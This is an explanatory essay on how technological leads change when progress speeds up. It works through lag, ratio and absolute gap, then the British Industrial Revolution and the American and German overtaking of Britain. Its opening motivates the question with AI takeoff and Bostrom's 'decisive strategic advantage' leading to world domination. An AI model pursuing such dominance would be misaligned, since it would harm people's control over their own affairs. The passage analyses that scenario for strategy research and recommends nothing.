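# Historical episodes in which faster technological change widened or eroded a leader's advantage

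## How a technological lead is measured and what speed does to it

A technological lead is the distance between the country, firm or project with the most advanced technology at a given time (the leader) and one behind it (a follower). The frontier is the best technology, or the highest productivity, that anyone has reached by that time. A follower can approach the frontier through its own inventions or through diffusion, the spread of technology by trade, copying, migration, publication or spying. Faster technological change could widen or narrow the lead. A head start of a few years amounts to a larger technological gap when progress is fast, but the follower also has more to copy and more to gain by copying it.

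People who study AI takeoff, a rapid rise in AI capability, care how speed affects a lead because they want to know whether an early lead in AI would shrink or compound. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts that question at the centre of AI strategy. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, an edge in technology and otherwise that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is the actor that holds the edge. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition. As KatjaGrace summarised his argument in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom holds that leading projects in some historical cases were a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and that a faster takeoff would widen the gap in capability. Whether a faster takeoff would widen the gap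 depends on which gap is being measured and on how quickly followers copy the leader.

### Three measures of a lead

The lag, or time lead, is how long the follower takes to reach the level the leader has now. The ratio lead is the leader's level divided by the follower's level at the same date. The absolute gap is the leader's level minus the follower's. "Ahead" ordinarily can mean any of the three, and one can grow while another shrinks.

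Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, criticized research on inequality for concentrating on ratios and absolute gaps and neglecting time. One of Sicherl's examples is the hourly pay of men and women in Finnish manufacturing, which grew fast for a period and then nearly stagnated. The same arithmetic applies to a technological lead.

| Year | Years since men earned what women earned in this year | Men's wage divided by women's | Men's wage minus women's (currency units, 1970 prices) |
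|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 11 | 1.43 | 1.58 |
| 1976 | 7 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 1981 | 11 | 1.31 | 1.75 |

Up to 1976 men's wages grew by about 5% a year and women's slightly faster. The lag and the ratio of men's wages to women's fell, while the absolute gap rose by about a quarter. After 1976 men's wages stopped growing and women's rose by about 1% a year. The ratio kept falling, which made twelve years of steady improvement in all, and the absolute gap fell too. But the lag went back up to eleven years, because women's wages took five years to cover what men's had gained in about one.

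The lags in the table count the years since the leader was at the follower's current level. One can also measure forwards, counting the years until the follower reaches the leader's current level, and the result may be quite different. Sicherl calculated that if Finnish women's wages kept growing at about 1.3% a year, they would not reach the men's 1973 level until 1996, a lag of 23 years instead of eleven. Historians can look up when the follower caught up in an episode that is over, but in a contest still under way the forward-looking lag is a forecast, and the only observed lags are for levels that both sides have already passed.

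Reaching the leader's present level also takes a follower much less time than catching up, because the leader keeps advancing. Suppose the leader's level is 1.61 times the follower's, and the leader grows at 10% a year while the follower grows at 12%. The follower reaches the leader's present level in a little over four years but needs about 26 years to catch up.

The lag has the advantage of not depending on the units. If one chipmaker introduces every generation of chip three years after a rival, the lag is three years whether chips are compared by transistor count, speed or the logarithm of either, but the ratio would differ each time. The ratio is the better guide to which side can outproduce or outspend the other. The absolute gap matters where quantities add up, as with ships in a battle line.

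### The basic relation

Suppose the leader's level grows at a constant rate g, and the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, L years later. The follower's level today is then the leader's level L years ago, so the ratio between them is the factor by which the leader has grown over the last L years:

ratio = exp(gL)

Here exp is the exponential function and g is a continuously compounded rate. For ordinary annual percentages, the same ratio is one plus the growth rate, raised to the power L. With a lag of five years and growth of 1% a year, the leader's level is 1.01 to the fifth power, or about 1.05 times the follower's. At 10% a year, it is 1.1 to the fifth power, or about 1.61 times. The follower copies the leader with the same five-year lag in both cases, but the gap between their levels is larger when growth is faster.

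The ratio rises during a transition. When the leader's growth increases from 1% to 10%, the follower keeps growing at 1% for another five years because it is still repeating the leader's slow years. After that, both grow at 10% and the ratio stays at 1.61. If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio keeps rising, which is the basis of Forethought's argument that one country might outgrow all the others. Even when growth is constant and the ratio is fixed, the absolute gap grows at the same rate as the two levels.

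All this holds the lag at five years. If faster progress also shortens the lag, the outcome depends on how much.

| Leader's growth per year | Lag | Ratio | Absolute gap when the leader's level is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 years | 1.05 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 5 years | 1.61 | 37.9 |
| 10% | 2 years | 1.21 | 17.4 |
| 10% | about 6 months | 1.05 | 4.9 |

In the last row, the lag shrinks in proportion to the rise in growth, so the ratio returns to its starting value. Faster growth raises the ratio only when the lag shrinks by a smaller factor than growth rises. If growth rises tenfold and a follower cuts its lag from five years to two, the ratio still rises.

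The same formula can also be used to calculate the lag from the ratio. Sicherl does this by dividing the logarithm of the ratio by the growth rate, and concludes that if both sides grow at the same rate, but faster than before, the ratio stays the same, the lag shrinks and the absolute gap grows. A follower behind by a ratio of 1.61 is five years behind at 10% growth and 48 years behind at 1%. Faster growth can therefore be described as making a fixed lag more valuable or a fixed ratio quicker to cover. The formula allows both, and which one happens depends on how followers actually copy.

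### Does copying speed up too?

Nelson and Phelps developed an early model of technological gaps in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They distinguished the technology people use from the level they would reach if diffusion were instantaneous. They were studying the gap between knowledge and practice within an economy, but their equations also apply to a leader and a follower if the technology in use is treated as the follower's and the higher level as the frontier.

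In Nelson and Phelps's first model, the technology in use is the frontier of some years ago, and the length of the delay depends on education. They had American farmers in mind. A well-educated farmer can read the technical literature and tell a promising new method from a poor one, while a less educated farmer prudently waits until a neighbour has profited from it. The delay does not shorten when the frontier moves faster, so the ratio of frontier technology to technology in use is exp(gL), where g is the frontier's growth rate and L is the fixed delay. Nelson and Phelps found this unreasonable, since the delay ought to depend on how profitable the unused techniques are.

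In the second model, the follower closes its gap with the frontier at a rate of c a year. When the frontier accelerates, the follower at first falls further behind, but the wider gap gives it more to copy, so its growth rises until it matches the frontier's. The ratio of the frontier's level to the follower's then stays constant at 1 + g/c, where g is the frontier's growth rate. If c is 20%, frontier growth of 1% a year gives a ratio of 1.05 and a lag of 4.9 years, while growth of 10% gives a ratio of 1.5 and a lag of 4.1 years. Tenfold faster growth therefore shortens the lag by only about a sixth, and it raises the frontier's lead over the follower from 5% to 50%.

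That result depends on c staying the same. If whatever sped up the frontier also made copying ten times faster, the ratio would stay at 1.05 and the lag would fall to about six months. Some changes do both, such as the telegraph, scientific journals and the internet. But even with a faster frontier, some parts of copying, such as training a workforce or building a power station, would not speed up. Nelson and Phelps were right to call their models partial and excessively simple, but the models do isolate the number that matters, which is how fast followers copy relative to how fast the leader moves.

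The lag itself can also get longer. In Sytsma's model of two rival economic blocs, wide use of AI can improve the technology and pay for more hardware, so the leader's advantage helps it gain a further one. Depending on the assumptions, the gap either closes through diffusion or compounds. Sytsma treats a hundredfold difference in income as extreme. With a fixed lag of five years, a ratio that large would require the leader's output to multiply by about two and a half every year. At any growth rate in the historical record, a follower that stays five years behind therefore cannot come close to a hundredfold gap.

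### Where the relation breaks down

The formula assumes that the follower repeats the leader's path, but some followers never do. The income gap between Mali and Britain has widened since 1800, and describing Mali as some number of years behind Britain assumes that Mali will eventually reach Britain's income level, which may never happen. In such cases the ratio and the absolute gap are still meaningful, but the lag is a guess.

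A follower country may also skip the leader's older equipment and go straight to the newer kind. A lag measured on the older technology will then overstate how far behind the follower is. If the follower adopts the new technology before the leader does, it has leapfrogged the leader.

The third problem is that progress can reach a ceiling. Sometimes the technology stops improving, so the leader's growth falls towards zero and the follower narrows the gap without copying any faster than before. In other cases the technology keeps improving, but the improvements add little to what its owner can do. One rival may then lead by a large measured ratio even though both can do nearly the same things, and faster change affects little besides that ratio.

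### Two senses of "faster change"

So far "faster" has meant a lasting rise in the rate of progress. It can also mean the arrival of a single new technology that resets a contest. The average rate of progress may barely change, but the leader's existing equipment and skill lose much of their value. The leader's position then depends on how much of the old advantage carries over into the new technology, which exp(gL) does not measure.

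Economists have reasons to expect major new techniques to erode a leader's advantage and other technological change to widen it. *Leapfrogging* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1991) proposed a mechanism by which technological leadership shifts between nations. Because the leading nation has long experience with the old technique, a major new one does not at first look like an improvement, and the leader may have no incentive to switch. A lagging nation has less experience to give up, and its lower wages let it enter the market with the new technique. If that technique eventually proves more productive, the lagging nation takes the lead. The published version, *Leapfrogging in international competition*, contrasts this with endogenous-growth theory (roughly, the view that progress comes from an economy's own investment and learning), which implies that technological change tends to reinforce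 the leader's position.

The condition about productivity matters because a new technology that never outgrows its early faults leaves the leader where it was. The leader also keeps its position if it adopts the new technology promptly, which a leader with enough money can sometimes afford to do even at the expense of its own older plant. In practice, the two senses are harder to separate, because steady progress in some industries comes as a series of new generations, each of which makes part of the previous generation's equipment obsolete.

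### The ten episodes

The historical evidence consists of ten episodes, from Britain's Industrial Revolution to the AI models of 2022 to 2026. Each has a recognisable leader, a technology that was advancing quickly or had just changed abruptly, and dates or figures good enough to quantify at least one of the three measures. The leaders include countries, navies and firms, because a pattern that held only for countries would be a weak guide to competition between companies.

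Ten episodes is a small sample, and they were chosen partly because they are famous. Historians write at length about leads that built empires or collapsed, and much less about contests in which the leader stayed modestly in front for decades with little consequence. The sample therefore probably makes the effects of speed look more dramatic than they are.

The episodes are also not independent of each other. Britain's loss of its industrial lead and the rise of the United States and Germany are the same event. The episodes on memory chips, processors and attempts to copy chips under export controls all come from the semiconductor industry, whose products run today's AI models. The United States appears in most of the ten episodes, usually as the leader. Counting how often the leader won would therefore provide very little statistical evidence.

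## Britain's industrial lead, 1760 to 1850

During the Industrial Revolution, between about 1760 and 1850, British manufacturers moved much of their production from hand tools to machines, and from muscle, wind and water to coal-fired steam. This put Britain ahead in cotton spinning, ironmaking and steam power for decades, even though foreigners could visit the workshops, describe the machines and often obtain examples.

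### The size of the lead

Britain's lead over its richest neighbours in income per head was smaller than commonly believed. The table uses estimates by the economist Angus Maddison, whose work the Maddison Project continues.

| British income per head divided by that of | 1700 | 1820 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Netherlands | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| United States | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
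| China | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| India | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The Dutch were well ahead of Britain in GDP per head in 1700 and still level with it in 1850, and the Americans were catching up throughout. Britain's lead became large only over China and India. The figures for 1700 are rough, and Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, note that Maddison's early data contain a good deal of "guesstimation". Maddison's British figures also include Ireland, which was much poorer. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, leaves Ireland out and estimates about $3,000 a head by the middle of the nineteenth century (in 1990 prices), compared with Maddison's figure of about $2,300 for 1850, but he puts the Dutch at around $3,000 as well.

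The three measures of Britain's lead over France moved differently from 1820 to 1850. The ratio stayed at about 1.5, while the absolute gap grew from roughly $570 to $730. Britain had passed France's 1820 income before 1700 and passed France's 1850 income in about the 1790s, so the lag fell from well over a century to about 55 years. Both countries were growing at about 1% a year by then, much faster than before, which is the case Sicherl described.

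Growth of 1% a year was fast for the time but slow by modern standards, and Britain grew more slowly than that for most of the period. Broadberry estimates that British income per head grew 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate that doubles income in about 145 years. *Dating the Great Divergence* (Goldstone, 2021) cites an estimate by Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills of only 0.27% a year from 1707 to 1822 and over 1% after that. In Broadberry's view, Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy shrank rarely and only mildly. Italy and Spain also had periods of growth, but later lost the gains.

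Britain's share of world output rose much more steeply than its income per head. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that the United Kingdom made about 2% of the world's manufactures in 1750, 4% in 1800, 10% in 1830 and 20% in 1860, when it was level with China. Maddison estimated that Britain's share of all world output was about 3% in 1700, 5% in 1820 and 9% in 1870, a rise that Tom Davidson and other writers on AI have used as a precedent. These shares depend on population as well as productivity, and Britain's population was growing fast.

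Historians disagree about when the gap with Asia opened. Broadberry and Zhai date it from about 1700, because they find that Britain overtook the Yangzi Delta, the richest region of China, only at the very end of the seventeenth century. Goldstone dates it from 1800. He points out that nearly all the growth in English income per head between the 1270s and the 1750s came in two half-centuries when the population fell, 1350 to 1400 and 1650 to 1700. He argues that before 1800 neither Britain nor Holland had incomes much above the earlier peaks of Italy and China.

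Part of this dispute is about definitions. Goldstone dates a divergence from when incomes keep rising despite population growth, while Broadberry and Zhai date it from when the leading Chinese region falls behind. Broadberry and Zhai's figures show that the gap opened partly because incomes in the delta fell, as farmland failed to keep up with population. By the 1820s, income per head in the delta was only about half the Dutch level. A good part of the lead over China therefore owes little to machines, so the European comparison is the better test of technology's effect.

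### Why visible machines did not spread

A spinner at a traditional wheel made one thread at a time. In the mid-1760s James Hargreaves, an illiterate Lancashire weaver, built the spinning jenny, which ran a dozen spindles, and soon 24 or more, from a single wheel. The device was simple, and the French had it within a few years. *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007) traces the transfer to John Holker, an English Catholic who fled to France after the Jacobite rebellion of 1745 and became the French government's inspector of foreign manufactures. In 1771 he sent his son to Lancashire to get a jenny, which the French set up in Normandy and copied.

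The adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country, was thus about seven years. The intensity of use, meaning how widely a country uses a technology once it has arrived, differed greatly. Britain had about 20,000 jennies in 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, almost all in state-aided factories, although it imported about 60% as much raw cotton as Britain.

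The economic historian Robert Allen attributes the difference to prices. A spinning wheel rarely cost more than a shilling, while a jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings. One woman worked either machine, so the jenny raised the cost of equipment per worker about seventyfold to save some of her time. This was worthwhile only where wages were high relative to the cost of equipment. Allen estimates that wages relative to the cost of capital were up to two and a half times as high in eighteenth-century England as in France.

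Allen tested the argument by calculating what a woman would have earned by buying a jenny to use at home. Many women spun part-time, and he took the equivalent of 100 full days a year as typical. If the jenny tripled her output per hour, she could make the same yarn in 33 days and save 67. He assumed that the machine lasted ten years and that repairs cost a tenth of its price each year.

| | England | France |
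|---|---|---|
| Price of the jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Spinner's wage for a full day | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price of the jenny in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Value of the 67 days saved each year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Yearly repairs | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving each year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

An English spinner who bought a jenny recovered her money in two and a half years, while a French spinner needed nearly nine years of the machine's ten-year life. Since other investments paid about 15%, the jenny was an excellent purchase in England and a poor one in France. Allen estimates that a jenny in India would have lost 5.2% a year, but this figure is much less certain because he had to infer the machine's price there from other prices.

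The same reasoning applies to invention. Allen estimates that the jenny cost no more than £500 to develop, mostly for years of adjusting its dimensions and linkages. Nobody had a reason to spend that money in a country where spinners would not use the machine.

### Prices, skills and the dispute over wages

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, use Allen's own data to identify a weakness in his calculation. Allen's spinner stops after 33 days and leaves an expensive machine idle for the rest of her usual spinning time. If she instead spins for 100 days and sells three times as much yarn, the return rises to 139% in England and 53.5% in France. The jenny would then have been highly profitable in both countries, and its failure in France would need another explanation.

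Allen later accepted that this scenario is more realistic. His reformulated model, in *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen, 2018), adds the other steps in making yarn, which the jenny did not speed up. The main one was carding, the combing of raw cotton into loose strands. By his figures, a pound of coarse yarn took one day to spin and slightly more than a day of other work. A jenny that tripled the speed of spinning would therefore cut the total from 2.07 days to 1.4, and would raise a woman's output by about half instead of threefold. Allen finds that the jenny was still profitable in England but not in France. The correction is fair, but it makes the result depend on who did the carding, because the jenny looks more profitable in both countries if children did it for very little pay.

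Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider disputed the wage figures themselves. They collected thousands of records of British hand spinners' earnings and found that spinners were badly paid even compared with other working women. Allen replied that the records do not give hours. Recorded earnings in the 1750s range from 0.2 to 16 pence a day, which he thinks reflects a mixture of full-time and part-time work. He added that much of the evidence on output comes from spinning schools and poor relief, whose spinners were unlikely to be the most productive. He had always assumed that a typical spinner earned 40% of a full-time wage, and the new averages roughly match that figure after 1730.

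Humphries and Schneider answered in *Losing the Thread* that employers paid by the pound of yarn, so when they considered mechanising, they had no reason to care how many hours a pound had taken. The price per pound also did not change in a way that could explain why the jenny appeared when it did. This seems to me a strong objection to Allen's account of the timing.

It weakens Allen's comparison between countries less, because the evidence missing there is French. His French wage comes from the English traveller Arthur Young, and Humphries and Schneider note that the comparison requires records of what French spinners were paid.

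Other critics consider skill more important than wages. Joel Mokyr stresses that Britain had many trained craftsmen, partly because of its apprenticeship system, and that they met scientists and engineers through societies across the country. With Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda, he has argued that British workers earned more because they were better fed and more skilled, and so produced more. If so, British labour was not expensive relative to its output, and high wages gave employers no special reason to replace it. They also found that English industry grew fastest in counties where wages had been low and mechanical skills plentiful, which is hard to reconcile with Allen's argument.

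Allen replies in a lecture, *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (Allen, 2010), that demand created many of the skills, and he gives watchmaking as an example. Well-paid people bought watches, which gave Britain the world's largest watch industry. The workshops in southern Lancashire that cut gears for watches later supplied the makers of textile machinery. Hargreaves, who could not read and had no scientific friends, fits Mokyr's account badly. Broadberry considers the two explanations complementary, and that is probably right, since high wages made machines worth having but skilled mechanics were still needed to make them work.

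On either account, a follower that had obtained a machine still lacked some of the complementary inputs (skills, energy, suppliers and institutions) needed to use it well. Cheap coal and high wages were hard to reproduce abroad, but skilled workers could emigrate, and Parliament tried to stop them.

### The bans on emigration and exports

In 1719 Parliament made it an offence to recruit skilled workers for employers abroad. It banned the export of tools for making woollens and silk in 1750, extended the ban to tools for cotton and linen in 1774, and added equipment for making iron and steel in the 1780s. It lifted the restrictions on artisans in 1824. The government licensed some exports of machinery from 1825, and Parliament repealed the rest of the ban in 1843.

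Samuel Slater became the best-known evader. He had served his apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used the water frame, the spinning machine Richard Arkwright patented in 1769. In 1789 Slater memorized the designs and sailed for America, posing as a farm worker. His employers in Rhode Island already owned spinning machines but could not get them to work properly. By the end of 1790, 21 years after Arkwright's patent, Slater had water-powered spinning machines running at Pawtucket.

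William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, did the same for the Continent. In 1799 he began building machines for the wool trade at Verviers, in what is now Belgium, and his son John later built one of Europe's largest engineering and iron works at Seraing. The historian David Landes estimated that 2,000 or more skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825.

Historians have generally judged the bans leaky. David Jeremy, who studied their enforcement, found that they did little to stop people or machines from leaving. France had the jenny three years before the ban covered cotton machinery and then hardly used it, which supports his finding. Slater's case is less clear, because the Americans lacked someone who knew how to run the machines, and the law did make such people harder to recruit. By the 1820s British machine makers were complaining that the export ban encouraged foreigners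 to build their own machines.

### The Napoleonic blockade

British competition may have held followers back more than British law did. A French spinner new to machines had to compete with Lancashire yarn made by people with decades more practice. The Napoleonic Wars interrupted that competition more in some places than in others, which allowed the economist Réka Juhász to measure its effect.

Napoleon lacked the naval power for a conventional blockade of Britain, as Juhász explained in an article for the London School of Economics, so he tried to keep British goods out of Continental ports. Smugglers still brought them in, but their routes shifted towards southern Europe, so British yarn became much harder to get in the north of the French Empire than in the south. The regions had not chosen their degree of protection, and Paris had not set it according to their prospects in cotton, so comparing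 them is close to an experiment.

Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that regions which gained more protection from the blockade during the wars of 1803 to 1815 added more mechanised spinning capacity. Regions that had more capacity because of the blockade still had more mechanised spinning in the long run. They also had higher industrial output per head up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not after that. In the 2014 version of the study, Juhász reported that as late as 1850, France and Belgium, both part of the French Empire during the wars, had larger cotton spinning industries than Continental countries that had not been protected.

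These results complicate Allen's account. If relative wages alone determined where machines were profitable, the spinning industries that mechanised behind the blockade should have failed once British yarn returned. They survived, which suggests that they had learned to produce more cheaply through learning by doing, the fall in cost or defects that comes with production experience. But the study compares regions, so it does not establish that the French Empire as a whole gained. Weavers paid more for yarn during the blockade, and some of the spinning in the north might otherwise have developed elsewhere in France.

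### How British engineers removed Britain's advantage

Trade protection made machines profitable abroad by raising the price of the goods they produced. British engineers also made machines profitable there by reducing their running costs, most clearly with the steam engine.

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines and burned enormous amounts of coal. British coal mines could run it on waste coal that nobody would buy, but elsewhere the fuel cost too much. The scientific ideas behind the engine came from Italy, Germany and France as well as Britain, but Britain was the only country where developing it was worth the expense, because it had the largest mining industry in Europe and the cheapest fuel.

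Engineers spent more than a century improving the steam engine. Allen's figures show that coal use in pumping engines fell from 44 pounds per horsepower-hour in 1727 to 3 pounds in 1847, or by a little over 2% a year. The engineers were trying to cut costs in Britain, but saving coal was worth most where coal was expensive.

If a French engine owner paid six times the British price for coal, roughly the ratio Allen reports for glassmaking, an hour of one horsepower in 1727 would have cost him as much as 264 pounds of coal cost in Britain, compared with 44 pounds for a British owner. By 1847 the figures would have been 18 and 3 pounds, so the gap would have fallen from 220 pounds to 15. French fuel would still have cost six times as much, but the French owner would have paid less than half what a British owner paid in 1727, so the price ratio no longer mattered to the decision to buy an engine.

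Spinning followed a similar course. Samuel Crompton's mule, which combined the jenny with Arkwright's rollers, and its later versions saved so much labour and capital that they eventually became cheaper to use than the spinning wheel even where wages were low. Allen calls this the tipping point. Until then, every improvement had extended Britain's lead, because only Britain was using the machines. Foreigners then adopted them quickly, going straight to the latest models because the older ones had never been profitable at their wages. In Nelson and Phelps's terms, the rate at which followers closed the gap was close to zero until the technology became profitable for them, and then it jumped.

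In his book of the same title as the lecture, Allen uses Landes's dates for what followed. Until 1850 the French, Germans and Belgians were only beginning to use British techniques, and older methods still dominated. Between 1850 and 1873 modern machinery displaced those methods, and Continental industry became able to compete with Britain's on equal terms. This was some decades before the United States and Germany overtook Britain.

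## How the United States and Germany overtook Britain, 1850 to 1914

Britain lost its economic lead gradually, and on some measures it had never led the United States. In 1840, American manufacturing workers already produced about twice as much as British ones, yet the average American probably did not become richer than the average Briton until after 1900. Germany passed Britain in total output before the First World War but did not pass it in output per worker until the 1960s.

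### Dating the change

| Measure | United States passed Britain | Germany passed Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing output per worker | before 1840 | about level in 1907 |
| Total output | before 1871 | between 1871 and 1913 |
| Share of world industrial output | between 1870 and 1913 | just before 1913 |
| Output per worker, whole economy | about 1890 | mid-1960s |
| Output per head | between 1900 and 1910 | after 1913 |
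| Output per unit of labour and capital combined | between 1910 and 1920 | between 1950 and 1973 |

The American economy was already 1.2 times the size of Britain's in 1871 and reached 3.4 times by 1913. Over the same period, Germany's went from three-quarters of Britain's size to 14% larger. Britain's share of world industrial output fell from 32% in 1870 to 15% in 1913, when Germany had 16% and the United States 36%. These figures come from *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021). The American dates for output per worker and per head come from *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Broadberry and Irwin, 2004), and most of the German ones from *Openness And Britain's Productivity Performance, 1870-1990* (Broadberry, 2001).

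Some economic historians think the United States overtook Britain earlier. Marianne Ward and John Devereux argue that American income per head was already higher in the 1870s. Frankema, Woltjer and Smits (2013), in *Changing Economic Leadership*, support them, estimating that American output per worker in 1910 was about 41% above Britain's, compared with Broadberry and Irwin's 25%. Much of the difference is in farming, where Frankema, Woltjer and Smits find that Americans produced nearly twice as much per worker and Broadberry and Irwin find near parity. The Maddison Project has moved towards the earlier date. Its notes, in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita Maddison Project Database* (2025), describe the comparison of the two countries as its most important correction. In the revised series, according to Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates*, incomes were equal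 until about 1870 and the United States then pulled away. The two sides' dates differ by about 30 years, but both accept that the United States had a wide lead in manufacturing.

Between 1871 and 1911, Germany narrowed Britain's lead in output per worker when the lead is measured as a ratio or in years, but the absolute gap barely changed. British output per worker was 1.68 times Germany's in 1871 and 1.32 times in 1911. British productivity grew by about 1.2% a year and German productivity by about 1.8%. At 1.8% a year, Germany would have needed 29 years from 1871 to reach Britain's 1871 level, but only 16 years from 1911 to reach Britain's 1911 level. With British output per worker in 1871 set at 100, the absolute gap was about 40 in both years.

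### Fewer farmers and better services

America's productive factories hardly raised its average output per worker in 1850, because few Americans worked in them. Manufacturing employed 11% of American workers and 33% of British ones, while farming employed 60% of American workers and 28% of British ones. The average American worker produced about $168 a year in farming, $410 in industry and $500 in services. If the United States had had Britain's mix of jobs but kept its own output per worker in each sector, it would have produced about 29% more per worker, enough to put it ahead of Britain. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the extra industrial and service workers would have been as productive as the existing ones.

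| American output per worker (Britain = 100) | 1840 | 1870 | 1890 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 78 | 92 | 97 | 109 |
| Manufacturing | 239 | 183 | 194 | 202 |
| Services | 85 | 77 | 104 | 119 |
| Whole economy | 94 | 94 | 100 | 125 |
| *Share of American workers in farming* | *68%* | *48%* | *42%* | *30%* |

The table supports the conclusion of *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (Broadberry, 1998) that both countries did so largely by moving workers out of farming and improving their services. America's lead in manufacturing was smaller in 1910 than in 1840, but its output per worker in transport and utilities rose from 12% below Britain's in 1870 to nearly double it in 1910. Broadberry and Irwin attribute this rise to high-volume, low-margin methods, which began on the railways and spread to steamship lines, telegraphs and telephones. These methods worked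 less well in banking, which depends on trust, and Britain stayed ahead there. American income per head also rose because a larger share of the population worked.

Germany followed a similar path. Farming's share of its workforce fell from 50% in 1871 to 35% in 1913, and its service productivity rose from 66% to 81% of Britain's between 1871 and 1911. *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* (Broadberry and Burhop, 2007) found that German manufacturing workers produced about as much as British ones in 1907. Germany was 39% ahead in metals and engineering and 14% ahead in chemicals, but 18% behind in textiles and clothing and 33% behind in food, drink and tobacco. The data cover less than a third of each country's manufacturing workers, so the figures for individual industries are rough.

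British factories therefore improved at roughly the same pace as American ones, much as a follower does in Nelson and Phelps's second model once the ratio has settled. The movement of American workers into sectors where the country already led mattered more. Some of the gain came from longer hours and more capital rather than from technology. American farm workers put in little more than half as many hours a year as other workers, so people who left farming also worked longer. The United States also used more capital, and in 1910 Britain was still about 10% ahead in output per unit of labour and capital combined.

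Broadberry thinks some relative decline was unavoidable as other countries caught up, but that barriers to competition also slowed Britain's response to new technology after 1870.

### Synthetic dyes

Britain lost its lead almost completely in some industries, which national averages don't show. In 1856 William Perkin, an 18-year-old chemistry student in London, tried to make quinine from a coal-tar chemical and instead got a purple dye, mauve. He patented it and opened a factory. Britain seemed well placed to make synthetic dyes because its gasworks produced plenty of coal tar as waste and its textile industry, the world's largest, needed dyes.

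British firms led the dye industry in the 1860s, but German firms overtook them in the 1870s, ending a head start of about two decades. By 1913 Germany made 140,000 tons of dyes a year, more than 85% of the world total. Ding's figures imply that world dye output had grown by more than 10% a year since 1876, far faster than any national economy grew.

The first synthetic dyes came largely from trial and error. In 1865 the German chemist August Kekulé proposed that benzene, the basis of many coal-tar chemicals, was a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists could then work out a dye's structure and plan how to make it. Within a few years two chemists in Berlin had synthesized alizarin, the red dye of the madder plant. This kind of work required university training, and in 1890 Germany had about twice as many academic chemists as Britain and produced about two-thirds of the world's chemical research.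 Britain had also relied on German chemists, and some of them went home. Perkin's teacher, August Wilhelm Hofmann, returned in 1865, and Heinrich Caro, who had worked for a Manchester dye maker, later led research at the German firm BASF.

The large German firms then built laboratories whose chemists searched full-time for new dyes and cheaper processes. Azo dyes made this search worthwhile because one type of reaction joins two components, and varying the components yields thousands of possible colours. The chemists also advised their firms on which outside inventions to buy. Some projects took longer than most small firms could have waited. Adolf von Baeyer synthesized indigo in 1880, but BASF did not bring synthetic indigo to market until 1897.

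Germany's patent rules helped its dye firms. The country had no national patent law before 1877, so its firms could copy British and French dyes and compete on cost. The 1877 law protected chemical processes but not the substances they produced, so a firm could profit from its research while its rivals still had a reason to look for another route to the same dye. Britain let German firms hold British patents without manufacturing in the country, until an Act of 1907 tried to stop this. But patents were probably less important than chemists, since Switzerland built the second most successful dye industry even though it did not protect chemical processes until 1907.

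The dye industry was too small to make Germany the overall leader. In 1911, German output per worker across the whole economy was still a quarter below Britain's.

### Did high wages keep Britain in old industries?

In the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues, low wages lead a follower to adopt a new technique before the leader does. The model has two countries, Britain and America, with equal workforces and equal productivity in food. Each country's productivity in manufacturing rises with its accumulated output, though each extra unit of experience adds less. Ordinary progress therefore strengthens whichever country specializes in manufacturing.

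Suppose people spend a fraction m of their income on manufactures, where m is more than half. If Britain makes all the manufactures and America all the food, British wages are m/(1 − m) times American wages, or 1.5 times if m is 0.6. If a new technique then arrives with a starting productivity of 80, and British productivity with the old one is 100, no British firm will switch. An American firm pays wages a third lower, so it can undercut British firms with any technique that starts above 67. A British firm that foresees being overtaken still has no reason to switch first, because other British firms would share the benefit of what it learned. The model also assumes that experience with the old technique is of little use with the new one.

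Low wages do not explain how the United States overtook Britain. American manufacturers generally paid higher wages than British ones, and their workers were already far more productive than British workers in 1840. Germany had lower wages than Britain, but its manufacturing productivity only drew level with Britain's. British firms did adopt new techniques in steel. Germany made more steel than Britain by the early 1890s, but Ding notes that in 1890 Britain made about four times as much open-hearth steel as Germany. Open-hearth steel was better and more expensive than the steel in which Germany specialized.

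British firms were the first to adopt the new technology in dyes, so according to the model their experience should have kept them ahead. The model could still fit if the research laboratory is treated as the new technique, because a British firm with a profitable dye had little reason to employ dozens of chemists who might find nothing for years. But under that reading, Germany's decisive advantage was its supply of chemists, and low wages mattered little.

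### Ding's case for engineers and machine tools

Ding argues that overtaking depends more on using technology than on inventing it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and finds uses in many industries. Ding thinks such a technology raises a country's productivity only after decades of diffusion, and that the country with the broadest base of engineering skill gains most. In the rival theory, a country rises by dominating invention in a few fast-growing "leading sectors" and earning monopoly profits from them. Ding compares the theories using Britain's Industrial Revolution, America's rise and Japan's later challenge in electronics.

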